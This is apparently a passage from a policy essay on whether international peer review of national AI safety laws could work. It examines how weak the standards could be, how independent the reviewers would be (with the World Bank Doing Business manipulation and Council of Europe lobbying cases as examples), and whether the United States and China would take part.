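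Some governments would not accept equal treatment of public bodies and private companies, according to Ævarsdóttir, who attended the committee's full meetings but could not join its drafting group. By December 2023 the negotiators were considering three options. The preamble's wording on privacy was also in dispute, and the Council of Europe's draft from that month had alternatives in brackets, one mentioning a "right to" privacy and another only "protections for" it. The drafting group produced the compromise on companies at the last stage, and the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate. Ævarsdóttir described the result as "à la carte".

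It is hard to prove which governments were responsible. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for their positions and learned that the papers were not public. Campaigners blamed the United States. In an open letter that Ævarsdóttir quoted, they told Secretary of State Antony Blinken that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking other countries to give up safeguards.

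The least willing governments probably weren't the only reason for the softening. A 2020 study for the Council of Europe had already listed advantages of a general treaty, including avoiding detailed rules that might be premature and could obstruct innovation. People could reasonably prefer general wording for those reasons even if every government were enthusiastic.

Article 22 of the treaty also lets any country give more protection than the treaty requires, and Norway has promised to apply the full obligations to companies. The reluctant governments got a way out for themselves without lowering the standard for everyone, which is better than a treaty set at the lowest common denominator. But a reviewer would have to measure Norway and Ukraine against different standards under the same treaty.

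Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because human rights law can give them content over time. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director whom Ævarsdóttir quoted, noted that committees similar to the Conference of the Parties had made the Council's treaties on data protection and cybercrime effective worldwide. The Conference might do the same for AI, but only if governments want to be strict with one another, and the negotiations on companies are not encouraging.

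### Standards that became stricter after disasters

Nuclear and financial rules are the main evidence against the argument that international standards would be weak. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government waited almost three days before telling the public. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty, which the Soviet Union signed, requiring a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could cross borders.

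Banking rules changed in a similar way. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors decide by consensus, sets international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, it raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. The FATF, which also works by consensus, adopted its first recommendations on terrorist financing within two months of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

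These cases are evidence against the second premise, because a government's limit can move quickly when voters are frightened or its own banks are failing. They are less reassuring about AI, because the disaster came first each time. A standard that becomes strict only after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it, though it might prevent the next one.

Even a disaster may not persuade governments to strengthen a standard written into a treaty. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The IAEA, however, revised its safety requirements in response to the accident. Expert committees draft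 those requirements, and the agency's 35-member board can approve them by majority vote. An AI standard would probably be easier to strengthen if governments left it to a similar body instead of writing it into a treaty.

### High compliance with an easy standard

If reviewers found that 95 percent of countries met a weak standard, that might mean very little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in a 1996 article in *International Organization*. Other scholars had observed that governments mostly keep their treaty commitments even without strong enforcement. The three replied that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

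Before adopting a requirement, the designers of an AI standard could count how many countries already meet it. If nearly all do, good review results will not show that the reviews changed anything.

By this test, even a modest requirement on AI incidents could be useful, because most countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment lacked stable arrangements for reporting them. Many of these countries would probably fail a standard that only required their laws to name an authority to receive reports and set a deadline in days. Setting standards at the lowest common denominator is less of a problem while most countries have so little in place, but the problem grows as they catch up.

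### Uniform rules and one bloc's law

A common standard could also be too uniform. A 15-day deadline is too long if someone has stolen a model's weights, and too short for a company that needs months of data to find out whether its hiring software discriminates. Requiring every country to have staff who can evaluate frontier models would make little sense in Andorra or Uruguay. Those countries could do better by arranging to get test results from a larger country's institute, and a sensible standard would let them pass if they did.

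There are good reasons for some uniformity. The OECD argues that differing definitions, risk categories and reporting requirements raise companies' costs and make efforts to reduce risk less effective. But few AI safety laws exist, so the differences between them are also useful evidence of what works. Within a few years, experience in New York and California may show whether regulators learn more from reports due within 72 hours or within 15 days. A standard that set either deadline now would discourage other countries from trying the alternative.

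In practice a uniform standard might be the EU's. The EU applies the AI convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, so it has an interest in reading the treaty to require no more than the AI Act does. It also wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all the current signatories joined and the EU got its way, it would have 27 of the 47 votes. The other members could refuse, because the Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, and in this case their veto would protect smaller countries from a dominant party.

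Copying the EU would not necessarily be bad, since its rules for frontier developers are more detailed than almost anyone else's. But reviewers could treat a departure from EU law as a fault without asking whether the alternative was safer. South Korea's 10^26 threshold, for example, is ten times the EU's. Neither figure has much evidence behind it, so a reviewer who marked Korea down for the difference would be enforcing a convention.

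### How quickly AI standards go out of date

Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, warned that attempts to regulate digital technology were in constant danger of becoming "prematurely obsolete". The report's own description of AI was already out of date in June 2026. It described existing AI as "narrow" systems limited to specific tasks, although general-purpose models had been doing a wide range of work for years.

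The AI convention shows how slow treaties can be. The Council of Europe began considering one in May 2019, before GPT-3 or ChatGPT was released. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and it cannot take effect before 2027. Every party would have to accept any later amendment, so a single government could keep an outdated clause in force.

The OECD can change its Principles more quickly because no parliament has to ratify them. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it updated their definition of an AI system in November 2023. It then assessed whether the text was still relevant, and its members revised it again in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. But two updates in five years would be too slow for a numerical standard.

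Compute thresholds can become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 by using about 1.25 × 10^25 in January 2028, after three halvings. A law that still had a 10^26 threshold would miss the new model, even though it would be as capable as the old one and probably as dangerous.

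Precise standards make it easiest to show that a law falls short, but they often go out of date fastest. A general duty to report serious incidents will still make sense in ten years, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities might need changes within one.

One solution is to put the lasting duties in the main text and the numbers in an annex that governments can change more easily. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has worked this way since 1987. A two-thirds majority, which must include most developed and most developing countries, can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. The members have tightened the timetable several times, always by agreement without a vote, but a reluctant government knows it could be outvoted.

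A fixed date for revising the annex would help less if governments kept the consensus rule, because the least willing could block every change when the date arrived. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance what happens if they fail to agree. For example, the compute threshold could halve every year unless all members voted to keep it. A government that wanted the looser rule would then have to persuade the others. But one strict government could also block a sensible relaxation, and the law might end up covering small developers whose models pose no threat. The scheduled cut should therefore be modest, and regulators should be able to exempt a model that tests show to be harmless.

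### A floor, grades and published objections

Governments could also separate what every law must contain from what the best laws contain. The minimum for incident reporting might be a named authority and a deadline in days. Reviewers could give a higher grade to a law that required a warning within a day or two and a full report later. The least willing government could still weaken the minimum, but it would have less reason to fight over the higher grades, because no government would have to reach them. The IAEA already separates its requirements from its softer guidance in a similar way.

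Grading practices above a minimum standard is probably the most useful remedy for weak standards, but it has problems. A minister whose law barely meets the minimum can still announce that it meets international standards, and few voters will ask about the grades. There is also little evidence so far about which practices are better, so reviewers should be willing to leave a practice ungraded until several countries have tried it. They should also check each year whether nearly every country meets the minimum, since that would be a good time to raise it.

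Governments would find it more embarrassing to weaken the minimum standard if their objections were published. The Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions secret, and the chairman of its AI committee defended this on the grounds that delegates need to speak without the public quoting them. He had a point, because delegates may find it harder to give up a position they have taken in public. Governments could keep the talks private and publish only the objections that remained at the end. Each country that had insisted on a weaker text would explain why under its own name, much as Norway and Ukraine have had to declare how they will treat private companies. When reviewers later examined that country's law, they could print its explanation next to their findings.

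## Whether reviewers would stay independent

Reviewers can misapply even a strict standard. The IAEA's 2007 team had a detailed list of requirements and still accepted Japan's nuclear regulator as independent, although the industry had captured it. Reviewers can make that kind of mistake in good faith, but they can also have their own reasons to go easy on a government or a company.

### Dependence and capture

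Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can change their report, and where they worked before and hope to work next. Few bodies are strong on all four. Governments choose the Venice Commission's members, many FATF assessors will return to ministries in other member countries, and a host government can keep an IAEA report from the public.

Capture means that a regulator or reviewer has come to serve the interests of those it is meant to judge. Dependence on them makes capture more likely but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer can take a government's money and still write an honest report. Proving capture usually requires showing that the dependence changed the text, for example by finding an earlier draft with a harsher finding.

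Reviewers of AI laws could be captured by the government under review, which wants a good report, or by AI companies, which mostly want light obligations. Capture by the reviewers' own profession is harder to notice. People with the same training may protect colleagues, or treat their field's usual answer as the only sensible one, without being asked.

### Governments that wanted a better result

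The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Like a review of AI laws, it depended on judgements about legal texts. After Bank staff reported data irregularities in June 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than three dozen interviews and about 80,000 documents.

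China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that the report overlooked their reforms. The next edition was ready for the printer in October 2017 with China in 85th place. Aides to the Bank's president asked about adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better-scoring of the two Chinese cities in the survey didn't work either, because the same change would have raised other countries too. Team leaders then looked for individual data entries that they could alter with a plausible excuse. They changed three, which moved China back to 78th.

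The Bank was negotiating a capital increase, for which it needed China's support. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. The officials had complained, as many governments did, and the Bank's own managers had a reason to please them. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes Georgieva as disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.

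In one of the three changes, the team gave China more credit for a law on secured loans after first refusing it full credit. A team leader told the investigators that this entry was ideal to change, because experts already disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had one like it. Most findings about AI safety laws could be manipulated in the same way. A reviewer who wanted South Korea to do well could decide that the ministry's power to investigate covers servers abroad, and nobody could show that the judgement was dishonest.

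The 2020 edition had similar problems. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking measured. The team altered Saudi data so that the country overtook Jordan as the year's top improver, and Machen and colleagues thought one likely motive was to show that the advice had worked. A reviewer can also be unfair to a government that has no influence over it. A senior official who distrusted Azerbaijan's government made the team withhold credit for three reforms that the team had checked and accepted. The World Bank (2021) ended the report that September, saying that trust in its research was vital.

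Azerbaijan had meanwhile been trying to influence a different group of reviewers. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly appoints some of its members, who are national parliamentarians, as rapporteurs to examine how countries treat their citizens, and sends others to observe elections. In January 2013 it voted down a report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan. Italian prosecutors later suspected a former Italian member of accepting more than €2 million from Azerbaijani politicians to support their government's interests, particularly over that report.

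The Assembly appointed two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights and a French investigating judge to look into this and other allegations. The Independent Investigation Body (2018) found that a group of people in the Assembly had worked in Azerbaijan's favour, though it could not establish that one organisation directed them all. It also found that several former members had broken the code of conduct by lobbying for pay, and reported a "strong suspicion" that certain current and former members had engaged in corruption. The investigators thought the gifts that gave the affair its name, "caviar diplomacy", were mostly symbolic and had not played a prominent role.

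According to the inquiry, the Assembly's main weakness was that it had no clear and open rules for choosing rapporteurs or the members of the committee that monitors countries. Without such rules, a government needs only a few friendly members in the right posts, rather than the support of hundreds. A body reviewing AI laws could make this harder by drawing reviewers at random from a list of qualified people, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest.

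### A dependency without a known distortion

The OECD's 2024 review of German AI policy shows a weaker link between reviewer and government. The OECD states that the review drew on a research programme financed by the German federal government, so Germany paid for some of the evidence about itself. Nothing suggests that this dependency distorted the findings. The OECD disclosed the funding, and its review criticised the government, for example for scattered AI projects in the public sector. Criticism alone doesn't prove independence, since a ministry may welcome complaints that support its case for a larger budget.

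In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions favourable to the product. Standard checks on the quality of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Sponsors may have influenced which questions the researchers asked and what they compared the product with. The German programme concerned work, innovation, productivity and skills. A government that pays for research on those subjects will probably get a review that covers them more fully than the powers of its AI regulator, even if the review is accurate.

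### The reviewers' own profession

For several years *Doing Business* gave countries better marks if companies could hire and fire workers more easily. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that this treated protection for employees as a fault, and the World Bank left the measure out of the ranking from the 2011 edition onward. Companies did not have to bribe anyone to get the measure included, because economists designed the index and many economists at the time held the view of labour law it reflected.

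A milder version of this complaint has already come up in AI. In August 2025 the United Nations set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on the technology's benefits and risks. The panel does not review national laws, but it is the nearest thing to a standing world body of AI experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more room than the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research of some of its best-known members. They complained that readers could not tell how the panel had ranked its subjects, but they did not doubt those members' integrity.

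The emphasis may still be right. The critics have a field of their own, AI policy and responsible AI, and one of them sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. But a review of laws on frontier models would mostly attract people who worry about catastrophe, and they would notice a missing duty sooner than an unnecessary one. Constitutional lawyers tend to notice the unnecessary duty first. A mixed team would be better than either group alone, provided that members could publish their disagreements with its findings.

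### How close AI experts are to the companies

People move between AI companies and government institutes in both directions. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These cases do not show how often other people make such moves, and none of them is evidence of favouritism.

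Former employees may also keep shares. A reviewer with $2 million of stock in a developer would lose $100,000 by recommending a strict law that lowered the stock's value by 5 percent. Recusal, or staying out of a particular decision, would be a poor remedy. An inspector who used to work at one developer can leave that company's inspection to a colleague, but a law on frontier models affects every developer at once, so the reviewer would have to withdraw from the whole review.

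Companies have a more direct role in writing technical standards. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the EU's AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved such a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The committee does not publish its members' names or employers, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing them. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched online profiles and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

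Large firms can also join through several national delegations. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who made the same point and turned out to share a line manager. Consultants do not have to say publicly which clients they represent.

The European Commission disputes this picture. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has no official figures, but that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts in a 2025 questionnaire (European Commission). Yet in January 2025 it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Both counts are flawed, because people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical, and freelance consultants with company clients could have described themselves as independent.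 Outsiders cannot settle the question while the membership is secret.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission, partly because the Commission checks the substance of the standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the academics Yeung and Shaw go further and argue that the Commission should itself preside over the rules for products that cause strong political disagreement.

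### The rules of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for the AI panel to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It bars employees of the UN system from joining but has no such rule for employees of AI companies. It also doesn't say when a member with a conflict must stay out of a discussion.

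The UN's AI panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce (United Nations, *Panel Members*). Governments had widely agreed to keep the panel independent of big technology firms, yet four of its 40 experts work for them, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine raised this as a possible conflict of interest when the General Assembly appointed the panel. In a case like that, it would be hard to tell company pressure from government pressure.

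An early draft of the panel's rules proposed an independent committee to help select members, but a later draft gave states a larger role, as Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) described during the negotiations. In the end, the Secretary-General recommended the 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them.

The EU set stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an expert may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one if that could affect their independence. A body reviewing AI safety laws could copy that rule almost word for word.

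### What distance from industry would cost

The obvious objection to such a rule is that it excludes people who know the subject. Frontier developers run most of the tests on their models and are the first to see most of the failures. Someone who left a developer three years ago may know little about how it trains models now. The European Commission makes the same argument about standards, adding that companies will be their main users and so need to understand them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise that would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and create a separate advisory council for companies.

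Excluding company employees also doesn't remove the companies' influence. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own models but then relied on the developers' benchmark scores. A team with no industry members could make the same mistake, and might be worse at spotting a misleading test.

This argument is strong for testing models and much weaker for reviewing laws. Reviewers need technical knowledge to judge whether a compute threshold covers the dangerous models or whether a required test would find anything, but not to judge whether a fine is too small, whether a minister can dismiss the regulator, or whether employees can safely report a danger. Former regulators and lawyers know more about those questions than a developer's engineers do.

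Some evidence suggests that public employees can do the technical part. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its research centre reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, would not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, because the two texts use different concepts of risk. There is also no shortage of willing experts. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, though that number doesn't show how many of them could evaluate a frontier model.

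It would make sense for company staff to give evidence to a review but not write its findings. Reviewers could question them, send them a draft to check for technical errors and publish their comments. Companies would still be heard, since they have many other ways to reach officials. For instance, Common Dreams reported that the UN's telecommunications agency was due to hold the first meeting of a separate AI commission in July 2026, with the chief executive of Salesforce as co-chair.

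### Which safeguards have worked

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but it is weak by itself. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Governments would probably make the same mistake if a review disclosed the reviewers' employers only in a footnote.

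Disclosure works better when outsiders can see it and somebody has to act on it. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. According to Tucker and colleagues, by July 2026 the UN panel had neither published declarations nor had a standing committee review them. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after journalists had asked, but a disclosure system should reveal them sooner.

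Recusal failed at the World Bank. The Bank barred *Doing Business* staff from scoring countries on subjects they had advised them about, but several told investigators that such conflicts were impossible to avoid. Even staff who gave no advice heard from colleagues lobbying for the countries those colleagues advised. A body that reviews AI laws should therefore not sell advice on how to do well in its reviews. It should also exclude anyone who is currently paid by a developer or owns shares in one, and use recusal only for smaller conflicts, such as those involving a reviewer's former ministry.

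Critics of the UN panel also recommend pooled funding, in which money from many donors goes into one account that no donor can direct to a particular subject. The panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and it had not published the amounts. Pooling would make it harder for a donor to reward a particular report. But the World Bank also pools its members' money, and the pressure over China came when the Bank needed those members to pay in more. Fixing each country's contribution for five or six years, before anyone knew which laws would come up for review, would avoid much of that problem, though a large contributor could still threaten to leave.

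Reviewers who can publish without the government's consent don't have to negotiate over the text to get it released, and the government can't suppress a bad report. Compromises are possible where a government won't grant this right. The Council of Europe's committee against torture, which inspects prisons, normally needs a state's permission to publish its reports, but it can issue a public statement if the state refuses to cooperate, as it did about Azerbaijan in 2024.

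Publishing a report doesn't protect it from interference while people are still writing it. China had no veto over *Doing Business*, and the changes happened inside the Bank days before release. The staff had no written rules for handling late changes to the data, so they had nothing to point to when a manager ordered one. Many also feared for their jobs, and those on short contracts could lose the right to stay in the United States. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, an outside audit, and keeping the rankings inside the team until they were final. For AI laws, reviewers could give their draft to an outside auditor before the government or their own managers saw it. They could later publish a list of every finding that changed and who had asked for the change, which would still allow honest corrections.

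Outsiders exposed Azerbaijan's lobbying. The European Stability Initiative, a Berlin think-tank, published its first report on the lobbying in May 2012. The Assembly did not set up its inquiry until January 2017, after Italian prosecutors had opened their case and Italian television had broadcast a programme about it. Outside reports can also come from people with their own motives. In 2017 a Brussels group published two reports claiming that the Assembly's critics belonged to a network serving Armenia. Reviewers of AI laws should invite outside reports and print them beside their own, but would have to ask who paid for each one.

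Campaign groups also started the dispute over the EU's standards committee, and journalists started the one over the UN panel's donors. In all three cases, the people who raised the problem had no official role in the review and did not need to be invited back. But they can only raise problems they can find out about. Corporate Europe Observatory had to reconstruct the membership of a public standards process from social media profiles, which would have been unnecessary if the committee had been required to list its members and their employers.

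## Whether the countries with the leading AI developers would agree to review

Strict and independent reviewers can still miss the laws that most need review. IAEA missions and UNESCO's AI assessments go only to governments that want them. Governments usually ask for a review because they expect to do well or want support for a reform. A government that has deliberately kept its AI law weak has no reason to ask for one.

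This selection problem is worse for AI than for bribery, because so few countries host the leading developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If every country except those two joined a review, it would cover the laws of countries with about a tenth of that computing power. The review's influence could be somewhat larger, since the EU's AI Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe.

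Relying on volunteers also makes the results look better than they are. If twenty participating governments got good reports, a reader might conclude that AI safety laws generally work, even though the reports would not cover the countries that stayed away.

### What the two countries have accepted before

Neither the United States nor China refuses outside review on principle.

| Review | United States | China |
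|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator (IAEA) | 2010, follow-up in 2014 | 2010, follow-up in 2016 |
| Security of nuclear sites (IAEA) | 2013 | 2017 |
| Money laundering (FATF) | 2006 and 2016 | 2007 and 2019 |
| Financial stability (International Monetary Fund) | First in 2010 | First in 2011 |
| Foreign bribery (OECD) | 1999, 2002, 2010 and 2020 | Never, because China has not joined the convention |
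| Human rights (UN Universal Periodic Review) | 2010, 2015 and 2020, but refused in 2025 | 2009, 2013, 2018 and 2024 |

China and the United States both had something to gain from accepting international review. China went through its 2007 evaluation because the FATF required one for membership. The United States avoided the IMF's financial assessments for a decade after they began in 1999. It agreed to take part after its mortgage market set off a global crisis, and in November 2008 the G20 leaders promised that all their countries would be assessed.

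In 2010 the IMF made the assessments compulsory for the 25 places whose financial systems could do the most damage to other countries. A similar rule for AI would start with the countries that host frontier developers. But the IMF's members had already accepted regular economic reviews under its founding treaty, and no treaty gives anyone a similar right to review AI laws.

A country can accept a review without acting on it. FATF assessors criticised the United States in 2006 and again in 2016 for letting people set up companies without disclosing who really owned them. Congress required disclosure in January 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect.

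### The American position

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the Venice Commission and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not include the IAEA, the OECD, the FATF or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but the president wrote that his review was continuing. The administration had already announced that it would leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO.

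The bodies that survived mostly deal with technical safety or help American officials pursue crime and protect American companies abroad. The United States would therefore be more likely to accept an AI review run by the OECD or modeled on an IAEA mission than one written by lawyers at the Council of Europe.

The president's remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November are less encouraging. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies quoted his next remark differently. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist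 regulation".

If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules, and his officials would probably treat an international review of American law as a step towards such rules. If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules from anyone, including Congress. AFP also noted that he had repeatedly turned down calls for international governance of AI because it might hold the United States back in its race with China.

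There is also little federal law to review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has voluntary agreements with five developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. If one did, the new regulator could host a review mission, as the nuclear regulator has, provided the White House agreed.

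### Who would ask for a review of a state's law

For now, the binding duties on American frontier developers come from the states. The IAEA takes review requests from national governments, so its model would leave the states out. The OECD, however, can work with people below the national level. In 2012 it published a review of the Chicago region after local business leaders had pressed for one.

The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. A letter inviting foreign experts to comment on a statute is probably not such an agreement. The Trump administration sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, a much firmer commitment than asking for advice, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020.

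Politics would be a bigger obstacle. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A governor might reasonably worry that a visit from foreign regulators would help the task force argue, in court or at least in the press, that foreigners were writing American rules.

The states could instead review one another. American insurance regulators have done this since 1990 through their national association. A team of outside reviewers checks each state's insurance department against common standards at least every five years, and all fifty states are now accredited. States take part because other states' regulators will then rely on their examinations of an insurer instead of repeating them. California, New York and Illinois could start something similar for frontier AI, and Tanner and colleagues report that California and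 New York have already coordinated their definitions of an incident. This would be a domestic review, but the states could invite a Korean or European regulator to join the team.

### China, and the bargaining between the two

China has presented itself as a supporter of international cooperation. At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

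China is also building its own institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary includes nothing about members reviewing one another's laws.

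Specialists at a forum that Tanner and colleagues organised noted that no Western country had signed, and thought the organisation offered few clear commitments. If it did set up reviews, China would be the only leading AI country it reviewed, and the reviewers would come from governments that want Chinese models and investment, which would give them strong reasons not to report frankly.

China already has rules that reviewers could examine. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the assessment also checks for politically forbidden content. Foreign experts who praised it as a safety measure could be quoted in support of censorship, so they would have to say exactly which parts they were judging.

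The United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on 19 November, but BigGo is a news aggregator and its report doesn't describe the guardrails.

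An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show either government whether the other has a regulator able to prevent the next incident, which both have reason to want to know. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments will want assurance that others are not undercutting them with laxer rules, and proposes an international agency to provide it. The two countries could start with a smaller step, giving each other their rules on frontier models and answering written questions about them, as governments do in the first phase of the OECD's bribery reviews. This would not require visits or an outside body, but it would not provide an independent judgement either.

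### The UN dialogue

The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first AI forum that all 193 member states could attend. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

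The UN texts behind the dialogue do not propose peer review of national AI laws. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly asks governments to share good practice and lessons and requires the scientific panel's reports to be non-prescriptive, so the panel could hardly judge a country's law inadequate. The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. The closest thing to peer review in an official text is still the reporting duty in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not in force.

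Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a plan that came out of Geneva to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues" without creating a world regulator. The think tank doubts that the plan can constrain the United States or China, but expects it to help other countries agree on shared baselines.

Before the session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Ministries that want trained staff and testing equipment will be more interested in a review proposed at the New York session if it comes with that help than if it only lists their failings. The UN can also be slow to start reviews. It adopted its anti-corruption treaty in 2003 and started reviewing members seven years later.

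The most powerful country can refuse to take part even in a review that covers every country. The United States did so in November 2025, when its turn came in the UN's human rights review, and the other governments could do little but postpone it. Before then, only Israel had missed its turn, in 2013, and it returned within the year.

### What reviewers could see

If one of the two countries did agree, reviewers of a law in operation would soon ask for documents that the government or the companies would rather keep secret, for different reasons.

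Companies will object that reviewers are foreigners, often from countries with competing firms, and a record of how a developer trained its model is valuable to a rival. But reviewers of a law can do most of their work without such records, by reading the regulator's log of what it asked companies for and what it did with the answers.

Test results on hacking pose a different danger, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a system is close to an instruction manual. Reviewers could choose ten cases at random from the regulator's log and read them with the technical details blacked out. The dates would still show delays, such as a regulator learning of a serious flaw in March and first writing to the company in August.

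Classified information is the hardest obstacle to review. The American order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", so a reviewer without clearance couldn't find out which models the policy covers, which is the first thing to check about any AI law. Nuclear reviewers never had this problem because the locations of power reactors are public.

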